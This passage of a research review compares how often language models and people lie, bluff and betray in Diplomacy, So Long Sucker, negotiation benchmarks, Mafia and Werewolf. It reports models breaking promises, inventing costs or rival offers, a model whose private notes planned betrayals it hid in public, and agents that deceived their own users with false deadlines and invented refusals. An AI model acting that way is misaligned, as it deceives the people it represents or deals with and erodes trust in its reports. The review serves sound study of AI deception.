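In the one false alarm, Germany promised not to interfere with a Russian attack and kept its promise, though it could have gained by breaking it. The method can detect a motive and an opportunity for deception, but not an intention. On a larger collection of games that included Cicero, people checked the method's flags against the orders and confirmed 73 per cent of them. The method hasn't been tested on general-purpose models such as Kimi K2, whose moves Cicero might predict less well.

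### How often people lie and betray

Peskov and colleagues (2020) asked people in 12 Diplomacy games to mark their own messages as true or false. According to Wongkamjan and colleagues' analysis of the data, the players marked 842 of 17,289 messages (4.9 per cent) as lies, or about ten per player per game. Only 286 of the lies were about moves. Others included false excuses and pretended loyalty.

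In the later games with Cicero, people marked 4.3 per cent of their messages as lies. They lied in 5.3 per cent of their messages to Cicero and 2.0 per cent of those to other people, perhaps because they didn't expect a program to hold a grudge. Recipients identified five of the 45 lies between people and flagged 157 other messages by mistake. Flagging the same number of messages at random would have caught about three of the lies.

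Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, measured betrayal by players' actions in 249 online games. They treated players who repeatedly supported each other's units as friends. The chance that a friendship would end was 35 per cent after two seasons and 23 per cent after ten or more. In one case, Austria invaded Germany after answering Germany's plan for a joint campaign with "Sounds like a perfect plan! Happy to follow through."

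Players who were about to betray a friend tended to sound more positive and talk less about future plans, but these cues were weak predictors. A classifier using such cues distinguished friendships that would end in betrayal from lasting ones 57 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent by chance.

The human lie rate of 5 per cent is not comparable with the models' broken-promise rates of 35 to 51 per cent, because the first is a share of all messages and the second is a share of promises, including those broken after a sincere change of plan. For example, a player might send 100 messages, ten of which contain promises. If she breaks four of the promises, two of which she never meant to keep, and tells three other lies, she has lied in 5 per cent of her messages and broken 40 per cent of her promises.

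Niculae and colleagues use yet another unit, calculating betrayal rates per friendship. They count an attack on an ally as a betrayal even if the attacker made no promise. The labels also come from different sources. People who mark their own lies leave out honest mistakes, whereas GPT-4o counted those mistakes as broken promises.

A fair comparison would require applying Duffy and colleagues' method to games between people. This would show how often people fail to give promised support, and help distinguish failures due to the game's ordinary difficulty from any that are peculiar to models.

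### So Long Sucker

Unlike Diplomacy, So Long Sucker doesn't allow players to share a victory. Mel Hausner, John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik invented it in 1950. As *So Long Sucker* (2024) explains, four players start with equal numbers of coloured chips, and the last player left wins. Players add chips to piles and capture a pile by matching the colour of the chip below. Anyone who runs out of chips needs another player's help to stay in. Players therefore need allies, but every alliance has to end before someone can win.

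In January 2026, the self-published *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* reported 162 games between language models. Google's Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly offered to hold other players' chips in an "alliance bank" and return them later. It then declared the bank closed and kept the chips. According to the write-up, Gemini never technically lied, but its promise to return the chips was false if it never intended to keep it.

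Private notes provide better evidence of intent. In one, Gemini planned to ally with Blue, eliminate Yellow and then betray Blue, but it publicly told Yellow, "I think we can both win if we coordinate." The write-up reports 107 contradictions between private notes and public messages. OpenAI's GPT-OSS wrote no private notes in these games, so this comparison couldn't show whether its promises were sincere.

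Gemini behaved differently when it played all four seats. In 16 such games, it never mentioned an alliance bank but mentioned taking turns in "rotation" 377 times. The write-up suggests that Gemini cooperates with equals and exploits weaker players. Alternatively, four copies of one model may tend to suggest and accept the same plan, without judging anyone's strength.

Some of the other evidence is weak. Gemini may sometimes have been right when it told opponents "You're hallucinating", which the write-up treats as an attempt to make them doubt accurate observations. A reader who commented on *So Long Sucker*, a summary posted on the forum LessWrong, found that Kimi kept misreporting who held which chips and claimed that players still in the game had been eliminated.

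A later version of *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* lowers Gemini's reported win rate in the longest games from 90 per cent to 70 per cent. It also adds 605 games in which one person faced three models, and people won 88 per cent of these. Gemini 3 Flash won 3.7 per cent of its games against people, and the phrase "alliance bank" appeared only seven times.

The write-up concludes that deception that works on models fails on people, but the models may have lost for other reasons. When a model could eliminate someone, it chose another model 86 per cent of the time, whereas picking at random among three opponents would have given about 67 per cent. People could therefore have won without detecting any lies, because the models were weakening one another. People also finished only about a tenth of the games they opened. Few quit after being eliminated, but some may have left because they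 were losing, which would make the human win rate look too high.

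## Bluffing about prices, alternatives and deadlines

Diplomacy players hide only their plans, but buyers and sellers also hide facts, such as the worst price they would accept, their other offers and how soon they need a deal. A false statement about any of these can change the agreed price.

### What a false limit is worth

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) uses the example of a bag of rice that the seller could sell elsewhere for $1.00 and the buyer could buy elsewhere for $2.00. These are their reservation prices. Any price in between leaves both better off, and their combined gain, which economists call the surplus, is $1.00. If each knows the other's reservation price and they split the surplus evenly, the price is $1.50 and each gains 50 cents.

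Now suppose the seller says "My cost is $1.60" and the buyer believes it. The surplus appears to be only 40 cents, so an even split puts the price at $1.80. The seller gains 80 cents and the buyer gains 20, although the buyer thinks the split was fair. Each extra cent of claimed cost adds half a cent to the price.

Overstating the cost may lose the seller a buyer who can't pay that much. Suppose the seller knows only that the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $1.00 to $3.00. An honest seller always gets a deal and gains 50 cents on average. A seller who claims a cost of $1.60 loses the deal 30 per cent of the time but gains an average of 95 cents on each completed deal, or about 67 cents overall. The buyer's average gain falls from 50 cents to about 25, and some trades that would have helped both sides never happen.

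Bluffing by both sides makes this worse. If the seller claims a cost of $1.60 and the buyer claims a budget of $1.30, no deal seems possible, even though the real surplus is still $1.00.

Revealing both limits removes the reason for this kind of bluff, but it doesn't guarantee fair deals. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, had models bargain with copies of themselves, scoring each negotiation from 0 for no deal to 1 for an even split. With seller's cost c, buyer's value v and price p, the score is:

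4(v − p)(p − c) / (v − c)²

A price of $1.50 for the rice scores 1, and $1.80 scores 0.64. In one condition, the models knew only whether a beneficial deal existed, and in another they knew both sides' limits. The extra information raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol from 0.71 to 0.83 but lowered that of xAI's Grok 4.7 from 0.71 to 0.17. A bargainer that knows exactly how much the other side can give up may demand most of it.

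### The usual bluffs

Bargainers can misrepresent much more than their limits. In the rice example, the common moves would be:

- **False cost:** the seller says the rice cost $1.60.
- **False budget:** the buyer says $1.30 is all it can spend.
- **Invented rival offer:** the seller says another customer has offered $1.90.
- **Invented authority:** the seller says its manager forbids any price below $1.80.
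- **False deadline:** the buyer says it has to leave in five minutes.
- **Hidden defect:** the seller doesn't mention that the rice is damp.

Hiding a defect is concealment rather than a bluff, since the seller makes no claim about its own bargaining position, but it affects the price in the same way. A false claim about cost is easier to identify in a transcript than an invented rival offer, because the prompt gives the true cost but may not mention other customers.

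### Lie rates in PieArena

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured lies in scenarios adapted from business school negotiation courses. Thirteen models played one another in three of these scenarios. In the first, a homeowner and a contractor haggle over the price of work. In the second, a recruiter and a candidate negotiate a job offer, including salary, start date and location. In the third, an inventor licenses an invention for an upfront payment and a bonus that depends on regulatory approval. Each model played 144 games per scenario, with up to six rounds of messages.

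An LLM judge that did not know which models were playing looked for "materially false factual claims", meaning false statements of fact that were important enough to matter. It used the scenario's prompts to decide what was true.

The lie rate is the number of lies a player told divided by the number of messages it sent. A rate of 39.9 per cent means about 40 lies per 100 messages. The share of messages containing a lie may be lower, because one message can contain several lies. The table shows the lie rate for eight of the models.

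| Model | All three scenarios | Price only | Several issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.9 | 24.0 | 47.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9 | 35.4 | 33.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.7 | 50.4 | 23.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.8 | 36.2 | 23.4 |
| GPT-5 | 22.6 | 28.9 | 19.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 18.2 | 22.7 | 16.1 |
| Grok 3 | 16.1 | 35.4 | 7.9 |
| Grok 4 | 11.3 | 20.6 | 6.7 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that xAI's Grok models are among the least deceptive. This is true overall, but much of the difference comes from the two scenarios, out of three, that involve several issues. When only the price was at stake, Grok 3 lied as often as GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3 Pro lied only slightly more than Grok 4.1 Fast. A different mix of scenarios would therefore change the ranking.

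Most models lied more when haggling over price alone than when negotiating several issues. The rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 6.4 to 46.8 lies per 100 messages. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a bargainer with only a price to discuss relies on stories about costs, urgency or outside quotes that the other side can't check. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception, lying twice as often when there were several issues. The explanation also depends on how the judge treated invented stories. If it counted a rival quote as false merely because the prompt didn't mention one, some of these lies are bluffs that no known fact contradicts.

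### Whether the lies paid

Players that lied more than their opponents tended to get slightly better terms. Zhu and colleagues analysed 3,270 multi-issue deals in which both sides gained. A player that told one more lie per message than its opponent took 3.2 percentage points more of the surplus on average. Few games had a gap that large. At a more typical gap of about 0.6 lies per message, the advantage was 1.9 points, or about 2 cents of the $1.00 surplus in the rice example.

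Even that may overstate the effect of lying. The analysis controlled for which models were playing, but a model might both lie more and bargain harder in the same game, and the hard bargaining could have earned it the better terms. It also left out the price-only games, where most models lied most.

Another set of games makes it more doubtful that lying wins price negotiations. Zhu and colleagues gave every player two private aids, a summary of the negotiation so far and a plan for the next message. With these aids, GPT-4.1 went from 37.6 to 62.1 lies per 100 messages in the price-only scenario, but its share of the surplus fell from 52 to 46 per cent. GPT-5 went from 28.9 to 12.9 lies and still took 60 per cent, the largest share of any model. Because the models' opponents had the same aids, these changes don't isolate the effect of lying, but they show that a model can bargain very well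 without lying much.

### When one side knows more

A seller who knows the buyer's limit should be able to choose its lies more carefully. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested this by varying which side knew the other's reservation price. Buyers and sellers traded ten cheap goods, such as rice, soap and tinned tuna. Each round, both sides submitted a price and a message at the same time. They traded at the midpoint of the two prices once the buyer's bid reached the seller's asking price, and got nothing if six rounds passed without a deal.

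GPT-5.2 rated honesty from 0 to 4. A 0 is an outright lie, 1 is a misleading statement that is technically true, 2 is withholding information without lying, and 4 is full openness even when it hurts the speaker. The table gives the range of average scores across five models, each playing against itself.

| Who knew the other side's limit | Seller's honesty | Buyer's honesty | Seller's share of the surplus |
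|---|---|---|---|
| Only the seller | 1.04–1.25 | Not scored | 28–42% |
| Only the buyer | Not scored | 1.01–1.26 | 62–68% |
| Neither | 0.96–1.35 | 1.45–1.81 | 46–60% |

Sellers were about equally misleading whether or not they knew the buyer's limit, while buyers were more honest when neither side knew the other's limit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues say that outright lies were rare, though an average near 1 could also reflect a mix of lies and silence. In one game, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed a minimum price about $1 above its real one.

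The side with less information got the better deal, which is the opposite of what bargaining theory predicts. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, where an extreme first offer pulls the final price towards it. Suppose the rice seller's limit is $1.80 and the buyer's is $2.40, and only the seller is told both. The buyer is told only that the seller's limit is between $1.20 and $2.10. It can't tell how unreasonable an offer of $1.20 is, so it might open there. The seller is told that the buyer can't go above $2.40, so it might open at that price. The midpoint of the two offers is $1.80, which would give the buyer the whole surplus.

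The judge also scored how readily the uninformed side believed unverifiable claims, with 2 as the neutral point. The averages ranged from 2.25 to 2.69 when only one side was uninformed, so these players were slightly too trusting. Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that the informed side's misleading claims weren't convincing enough to move the price. This fits the results better than their explanation in another passage, that misleading claims and trusting listeners made the prices uneven. A buyer who believed a false cost would pay more, and these buyers paid less.

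### Training for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by rewarding it for the share of the surplus it captured. Honesty and deception were not part of the reward. When they trained only the buyer, and the buyer knew both limits, the average price fell by 45 per cent of the surplus, or 45 cents in the rice example, and the buyer's honesty score fell by 0.35. Training only the seller raised the price by 35 or 47 per cent of the surplus, depending on the training method, and lowered the seller's honesty score by up to 0.72. With one method, the average price rose above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average.

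The evidence is stronger for sellers than for buyers. When the researchers compared the trained models with a different baseline, training the buyer changed its profits and honesty very little.

Training one model to play both buyer and seller moved prices in the seller's favour instead of producing fair deals. Fewer negotiations ended in a deal, and the two sides together lost up to 14 per cent of the available surplus. When neither side knew the other's limit, the seller's honesty fell by between 0.24 and 0.43.

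Training for profit seems to have made the models less honest, but most of the profit probably came from tougher pricing rather than lying. In the example that Miceli-Barone and colleagues publish, the trained and untrained models write almost the same bland pleasantries and differ mainly in their offers, which are more extreme after training. Some of the fall in honesty might reflect those offers, since the judge read the whole negotiation and could have treated an extreme price as misleading.

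### Bluffing through offers

A bargainer can also mislead without making any claim. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied a buyer and a supplier negotiating a quantity and a total payment, where the buyer knows more about customer demand. A buyer that expects strong demand can make the same modest offers as one that expects weak demand, so that the supplier asks for less. The supplier can respond by offering a small order on terms that only a buyer expecting weak demand would want.

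Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models. The prompts included the payoffs and probabilities but no advice on which contracts to offer or what to infer from the other side's offers. When models played against themselves, the buyer took 40 per cent of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen.

These shares don't show which buyers concealed their demand most successfully. A buyer can also do well because the supplier is careless, and the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations. The cost of delay, which the prompts stated for each side, explained 90 per cent of the variation in shares that the experiment's design produced.

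Limiting the models to exchanging numbers, without messages, changed how the gains were split. GPT-5-mini's share as a buyer rose from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent, while results for the stronger Google models shifted in the seller's favour. The messages therefore affected the terms, but in GPT-5-mini's case they had hurt the buyer, who held the secret.

### Bargaining for a user who is present

In these experiments, the model receives its instructions at the start and then bargains alone. In practice, the person it represents may follow the negotiation and answer questions. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this involvement changes how the model behaves in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*. They ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models and seven games, including sales of a car and a bicycle. In some, the prompt contained the user's preferences. In others, one side's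 model had to learn them from a simulated user, consult that user privately and get approval for the final deal.

Models presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17.4 per cent of negotiations with a user present, compared with 2.9 per cent without one. One user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and told the model not to invent a stricter limit. The model clearly bluffed anyway, telling the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable". Part of the increase may occur simply because a conversation with a user can give the model more flexible preferences to misstate.

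Other misconduct towards the opposing side also increased, from 2.6 to 5.5 per cent of negotiations. Most cases were wrong statements about the negotiation itself. In one, a model said the other side had raised its offer by $1,000 when the increase was $200. That could easily be a mistake. Unsupported urgency, such as threatening to go to other buyers in a game that had none, is more likely to be a bluff, and it rose from 0.2 to 0.9 per cent.

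These percentages are much lower than the lie rates in *PieArena*, but the two papers measure different things. Pan and colleagues report the share of negotiations with at least one instance of a narrow type of misconduct, which doesn't include stating false costs or budgets. Zhu and colleagues divide the number of important factual lies by the number of messages.

Some models also misled the users they were working for, in 14.3 per cent of negotiations. One model told its user that the seller refused to lower the price, which the seller had never said. Another used a false deadline, a standard tactic against opponents, on its own user. It said it would finalise the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, though the game had no time limit.

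The misconduct does not seem to have helped the models earn more, as its correlation with earnings was close to zero. Models with a user earned 13.7 per cent more on average, but this gain came from the information the user gave. It disappeared when the user replied to everything with a neutral message such as "I'll leave it to you", even though misconduct towards users still occurred in 8.6 per cent of those negotiations.

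### Deception or accepted practice

Under the definition used here, a seller that knows its cost is $1.00 and says it is $1.60 has lied. It is less clear whether the seller has done anything wrong, because people expect some bluffing in a negotiation. For example, the American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers from making false statements of material fact, but under an official comment, claims about what settlement a client would accept ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact.

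On that view, "I won't sell for less than $1.60" is a normal bargaining move, while "my cost is $1.60" and "another customer has offered $1.90" are false statements of fact. All three could have the same effect on the price, but an experienced buyer won't take the first at face value and may have no reason to doubt the others.

People who negotiate make similar distinctions. Robinson, Lewicki and Donahue (2000), in *Extending and Testing a Five Factor Model of Ethical and Unethical Bargaining Tactics*, asked people how appropriate various tactics were. The most acceptable group, called traditional competitive bargaining, includes making an extreme opening demand and pretending to be in no hurry. People were less accepting of false promises and of misrepresenting information. Many negotiators therefore find it fairly acceptable to hide a deadline, but they wouldn't necessarily accept inventing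 one.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues scored honesty about reservation prices, where people tolerate bluffing most. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of something like bad character than an invented rival offer or a hidden defect would be. But tolerance of bluffing depends on both sides knowing the custom. A shopper haggling with a company's model may assume that software reports costs accurately, and for that shopper a false cost is an ordinary deception.

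### How often people lie when they bargain

In experiments with people, rates of lying have varied widely with the type of lie and the opportunity to tell it. In *A Nasty but Effective Negotiation Strategy*, O'Connor and Carnevale (1997) studied negotiations over several issues, including one on which both sides secretly wanted the same outcome. A negotiator could pretend to want something else on that issue, then "give way" in return for a real concession. About 28 per cent of negotiators misrepresented their preference this way.

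In *Curtailing Deception*, Schweitzer and Croson (1999) studied negotiators who knew of a problem that weakened their position. None of them disclosed it unless asked. When the other side asked directly, 61 per cent admitted the problem and 39 per cent lied.

These figures can't be compared directly with Gemini 3 Pro's 39.9 per cent or Claude Sonnet 4.5's 31.7 per cent, because the human figures are shares of negotiators who told one particular lie, while the model figures are lies per message on any important fact. A model that sends six messages per negotiation and tells 20 lies per 100 messages averages 1.2 lies per negotiation, but those lies could be spread across every negotiation or concentrated in a small minority.

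Zhu and colleagues had business students bargain with GPT-5, but they compared how much money each side made, not how honest each side was. In a property sale with a $200,000 surplus, GPT-5 took 60 per cent of the surplus on average. In a job negotiation with several issues, the students took 54 per cent, a lead small enough to be due to chance. The lie rates above come from games between models.

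The same experiments could supply the missing comparison. The researchers' software saved full transcripts of 144 sessions between students and GPT-5, so the judge could apply the same definition of a lie to both sides. Students might still lie to GPT-5 at a different rate than they lie to one another. Diplomacy players lied more often to Cicero than to other people, and students who know they are haggling with a program may also feel freer to bluff.

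## Tactic frequencies of models and human players compared

A fair comparison of lying rates between the students and GPT-5 would require the same judge, the same situations, and an adjustment for how much each side writes. Few comparisons of people and models meet all three conditions, and most measure something other than lying.

### What a fair comparison needs

How often players use a tactic depends partly on the situations they face. Suppose other players accuse a model impostor twice per game and a human impostor once. The model will make more denials per game even if it responds to each accusation as a person would.

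The simplest solution is to have models play the same opponents that people played. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) did this for rock-paper-scissors in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*. They used the records of 411 people who had played 300-round matches against one of 15 simple programs. Four models then played the same programs with the same scoring and with prompts adapted from the people's instructions. The strongest models won more often than people, and easier opponents can't explain the difference.

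Players don't talk in this game. Matching is harder in games with conversation, because a model can answer the same message that a person answered, but the two conversations diverge after that.

The same coder also needs to label both the models' and the human players' messages, since a difference between coders can look like a difference in play, as the conflicting Among Us figures for equivocation showed. A single coder can still bias the comparison if it is more accurate on one side. For example, an LLM judge that recognises hedging in a model's full sentences but misses it in hastily typed human chat would make models look more evasive than people. Researchers can test for this by comparing the judge's labels with human labels, separately for models and people.

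Finally, models often write far more than people do. This can change which side appears to use a tactic more, as the Mafia results below show.

### The distance between two sets of tactics

To summarise how differently two groups play, researchers can treat the share of each tactic as a coordinate and measure the straight-line distance between the groups. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares for people, and q₁, q₂ and so on are the shares for a model, the distance is:

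d = √((p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + …)

It is 0 when the shares are identical. It reaches its maximum of about 1.41 when each group uses only one tactic and the two tactics differ. The figures in this example are invented.

| Tactic | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Accusing | 20% | 30% |
| Questioning | 30% | 20% |
| Defending | 30% | 20% |
| Giving evidence | 20% | 30% |

Each share differs by 0.1, so the distance is √(4 × 0.1²) = 0.2. The distance doesn't show which tactics the model overuses. It also needs to be compared with the distance between two groups of people, since they wouldn't play identically either.

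### Eight tactics in Diplomacy

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, come closest to a matched comparison of conversation. Their coding scheme has eight tactics:

- discussing the sender's or recipient's moves;
- sharing information about other players;
- giving reasons for a move;
- building rapport;
- apologising;
- greeting or complimenting the recipient;
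- reassuring the recipient;
- sharing personal thoughts or feelings.

The sample consisted of 1,000 negotiation phases from games on the website webDiplomacy, whose administrator had selected games with several experienced players. A phase contains the messages that players sent before one set of orders. In each phase, a model took over one player's seat and replied to the other player's last message. Its prompt included the board, the previous orders, the recent conversation and an instruction to get the other player to make moves that would help the model's position. It didn't mention lying.

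The three models were Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral's Magistral, and a version of Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Magistral is three times as large as the other two, but all three are small by current standards, so leading models may behave differently.

An LLM judge decided whether each tactic was present. Li and colleagues scored each answer 1 or 0, divided it by the number of sentences and averaged the results over all phases. They then calculated the straight-line distance between people and each model, using these rates per sentence instead of shares. They also calculated the cosine distance, which compares only the mix of tactics. A model that used every tactic half as often as people did would have a cosine distance of 0 from them but a positive straight-line distance. The paper mentions three distances but defines only these two.

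Magistral's tactic frequencies were the closest to those of human players, and the R1-trained model's were the furthest. The R1-trained model differed most from people in how often it discussed moves and shared information about other players. All three models expressed personal thoughts and offered reassurance less often than people did.

The published messages show the contrast. The R1 model writes lines such as "Let us continue to work together" and often doesn't name any orders. One human player says of England, "as long as they die, I'm content", and another promises to check for messages before the following night. Li and colleagues conclude that models show too little rapport, flexibility and emotional expression.

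The paper's own word counts, based on standard word lists, complicate this conclusion. They measure how often each side used three kinds of language. The table gives the average rates on the paper's scale, before any further training.

| Kind of language | People | Llama 3.1 8B | R1-trained Llama | Magistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships, commitment and politeness | 0.317 | 0.455 | 0.630 | 0.505 |
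| Reasoning | 0.253 | 0.284 | 0.179 | 0.181 |
| Emotion | 0.184 | 0.138 | 0.205 | 0.154 |

All three models used more words about relationships, commitment and politeness than people did, and the R1 model used about twice as many. The models may therefore express plenty of goodwill, but in stock phrases that the judge doesn't always count as rapport or reassurance. In one published example, a message is labeled as containing an apology when it has none. It isn't labeled as reassurance, although the model tells its ally it is confident that they will achieve their goals.

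The judge agreed moderately well with three experts on a test set of 128 messages, and better than crowd workers did. But personal thoughts, one of the two tactics that models seemed to use too little, was one of the hardest for the judge to label.

Li and colleagues' adjustment for length may also exaggerate the gap. The judge gives each message a single yes or no for a tactic, however often the tactic occurs, and that score is divided by the number of sentences. A one-sentence message with a compliment therefore scores 1, while a five-sentence message scores 0.2 even if three of its sentences are compliments. Many of the published model messages have three or more sentences, so models could appear to use every tactic too little because they write more. Cosine distance is less affected, since longer messages lower all eight rates together.

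### What the Diplomacy comparison leaves out

None of the eight labels depends on whether a message is true. A promise of support counts as discussing a move whether or not the sender intends to keep it. Austria's "perfect plan" reply to Germany, sent before an invasion, would get the same labels as a sincere reply. The distances therefore measure negotiating style, and a model could match people on all eight tactics while lying much more or less often than they do.

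Some human games have truth labels. Li and colleagues tested their judge on messages from games in which players had marked about 5 per cent of their own messages as lies, but they used other, unlabelled games to compare human players with models.

Li and colleagues also tried to make the models more like people by training them on 18,420 human messages from phases in which the player gained territory. This narrowed most of the gaps, especially for rapport, compliments and apologies, but not those for personal thoughts and reassurance. The overall change was small. Cosine distance improved by 2.2 per cent for the R1 model and 0.7 per cent for Magistral, and the word rates barely changed. They did not test whether the trained models won more games, and one can't tell from their labels whether the training made the models more or less honest.

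### Listening and bluffing in a house sale

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models in a negotiation over a house. Both sides knew the asking price of $240,000 and what similar homes had sold for. The buyer could pay up to $235,000 and the seller could accept as little as $225,000. The human negotiations came from an earlier study. Each of four small OpenAI models played 100 games against itself, with prompts similar to the instructions given to the people.

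GPT-4.1 labelled the strategy at each turn without a fixed list. It produced 72 different labels, which the researchers merged into 12 categories with the help of clustering software. Three people checked a sample. Their agreement with one another had a kappa of 0.67, and their average agreement with GPT-4.1 was 0.62.

The clearest difference was in "active listening and empathetic probing", such as asking what the other side needs, which made up about 30 per cent of human strategies but under 5 per cent of every model's. Two of the models relied more on starting from an extreme price and conceding gradually, which made up 50 per cent of GPT-4.1-nano's strategies and 34 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's, compared with 18 per cent of people's.

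Differences in bluffing were much smaller. The judge found that o4-mini invented alternatives, such as a non-existent rival offer, 7 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for GPT-4.1-nano and 3 per cent for people. The other two models did so less often than people. If o4-mini's figure is a share of its 100 games, a gap between 7 and 3 per cent in samples of about that size could easily be due to chance.

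The models invented alternatives more often in variants of the task that left out the details of the house and its neighbourhood. Perhaps they made up facts because they had fewer real ones to argue from. People might do the same, but Shah and colleagues have no human results for those variants.

Sellers played by o4-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano also often revealed their lowest acceptable price early, against their instructions, even though this is the fact a seller most needs to hide. The median price was $230,000 when people negotiated and $226,300 when o4-mini did. A comparison based only on invented alternatives would make o4-mini seem more deceptive than people, but it would leave out these disclosures.

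People took 5.6 turns on average and the models averaged between 5.0 and 6.2, so they had about as many chances to use each strategy. But people bargained with other people, while each model bargained with a copy of itself. People may ask more questions because the other person responds to them, and a model may get little encouragement to do so from its copy. Having people and models bargain with the same opponents would help show whether the difference comes from the players or from their opponents.

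### Finding the mafia in human and model games

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) measured how easily a reader could identify the deceivers. GPT-4o played all ten players, including two mafiosi, in 35 games of Mafia. Players could speak whenever they chose, as in an online chat, instead of taking turns.

The human games came from *Putting the Con in Context* (2022), for which Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero paid people to play online. Kao and colleagues used 28 of the 44 games, leaving out those with technical problems or players who didn't vote. GPT-4 Turbo read each game up to the end of a given day and named two suspects, without being told anyone's role.

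The detector named at least one mafioso in 52.27 per cent of the model transcripts and 58.62 per cent of the human ones, and both mafiosi in 8.09 and 12.64 per cent respectively. Kao and colleagues conclude that models deceive better than people, and that this holds whichever day the transcript ends. The table shows how often the detector named at least one mafioso, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

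| Transcript up to | Model games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 11 of 35 (31%) | 13 of 28 (46%) |
| Day 2 | 18 of 35 (51%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |
| Day 3 | 22 of 32 (69%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| Day 4 | 7 of 9 (78%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| All transcripts | 58 of 111 (52%) | 51 of 87 (59%) |

On day 4, the detector did better on the model games, so the overall result does not hold for every day. The day 4 figures cover too few games to show that models become easier to detect, and the overall gap of 6.4 percentage points is too small to show that they are harder to detect. The gap would have a margin of error of about 14 points if all the transcripts were independent, but the same game appears up to four times. Counting each game once would raise the margin to about 25 points.

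The difference in the number of players also accounts for about 2.5 points of the 6.4-point gap. The human games were slightly smaller on average, so random guesses would find at least one mafioso in 40.3 per cent of them, compared with 37.8 per cent of the model games.

Silence may have been another easy clue in the human games. In Ibraheem and colleagues' full set of games, 72 of the 421 players never spoke, and 69 of these were ordinary bystanders. A detector could find human mafiosi more easily just by ruling out silent players, even if the mafiosi lied well.

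Kao and colleagues treat everything the mafia said as a lie, but deceivers also tell the truth, as Ibraheem and colleagues point out. Detection accuracy is better understood as a measure of how well the mafia blended in with the bystanders in their own games. Those bystanders were other copies of GPT-4o in the model's games and other people in the human games.

The human players were also probably not skilled liars. They earned $2.50 plus payment for waiting and learned the game from a short video. Ibraheem and colleagues describe three of the players' tactics: claiming that it was too early to decide, accusing someone they knew to be innocent, and inventing a motive for another player. One mafioso wrote, "It's a shot in the dark." The paper gives no frequencies for these tactics.

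### How message length can reverse a ranking

The two sets of Mafia games differed most in how much the players wrote. GPT-4o's messages averaged 110 words, compared with 6 for people's. The model games also had more messages, 269 per game compared with 73. A typical model game therefore contained about 29,500 words, and a typical human game about 430.

Kao and colleagues considered whether so much text had confused the detector, but rejected this explanation because accuracy rose as the detector read more days. However, later transcripts also show who died at night, and the mafia kill only bystanders. In a ten-player game, a random pair of suspects includes at least one mafioso 38 per cent of the time. Excluding each night's victim would raise this to 42 per cent after one night, 46 per cent after two and 52 per cent after three. Accuracy could therefore rise each day even if the extra text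 made the detector worse at judging what people said.

Message length matters even more when researchers count tactics. Suppose every GPT-4o message contains one accusation and one in ten human messages does. The table combines these invented rates with the real message lengths and message counts.

| Accusations | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Per message | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Per 100 words | 0.9 | 1.7 |
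| Per game | 269 | 7 |

The model makes ten times as many accusations per message as people do, but people make almost twice as many per word, because the model's messages are much longer. The per-message rate measures how often a player who takes a turn accuses someone, and the per-word rate measures how much of the conversation consists of accusations.

Recording only whether each message contains an accusation can also exaggerate the difference between models and humans when their messages differ in length. Suppose that any six-word stretch of text has a 10 per cent chance of containing an accusation, whoever wrote it. About 10 per cent of the human messages would then contain one, compared with about 86 per cent of the model's longer messages, even though both groups accuse equally often per word.

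Li and colleagues' human Diplomacy games show how the amount of text can affect results. Players who used any of the eight tactics in a phase tended to gain more territory, but players who talk more also use more of every tactic. When Li and colleagues counted how often players used each tactic and adjusted for the amount of text, discussing moves and building rapport were still associated with larger gains, while giving reasons, offering reassurance and sharing information were associated with smaller ones.

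Researchers could compare only messages of similar length, but GPT-4o's and people's Mafia messages may hardly overlap in length. They could also limit models to about six words per message, which would make the counts easier to compare but may change which tactics the models choose. Reporting frequencies both per message and per word would at least show whether a result depends on the unit.

### Human tactics in Werewolf

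*Werewolf Among Us* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) has the clearest figures for ordinary human play. It covers 26,647 labelled utterances from 199 filmed games, nearly all of them One Night Ultimate Werewolf. Some recordings came from a research project and the rest from YouTube, where the players were generally more experienced. The table shows labels per 100 utterances.

| Tactic | Research recordings | YouTube |
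|---|---|---|
| Questioning someone | 12.0 | 16.4 |
| Accusing someone | 11.5 | 13.6 |
| Defending oneself or someone else | 9.8 | 12.9 |
| Giving evidence | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Stating one's own role | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Calling for an action | 4.1 | 5.6 |

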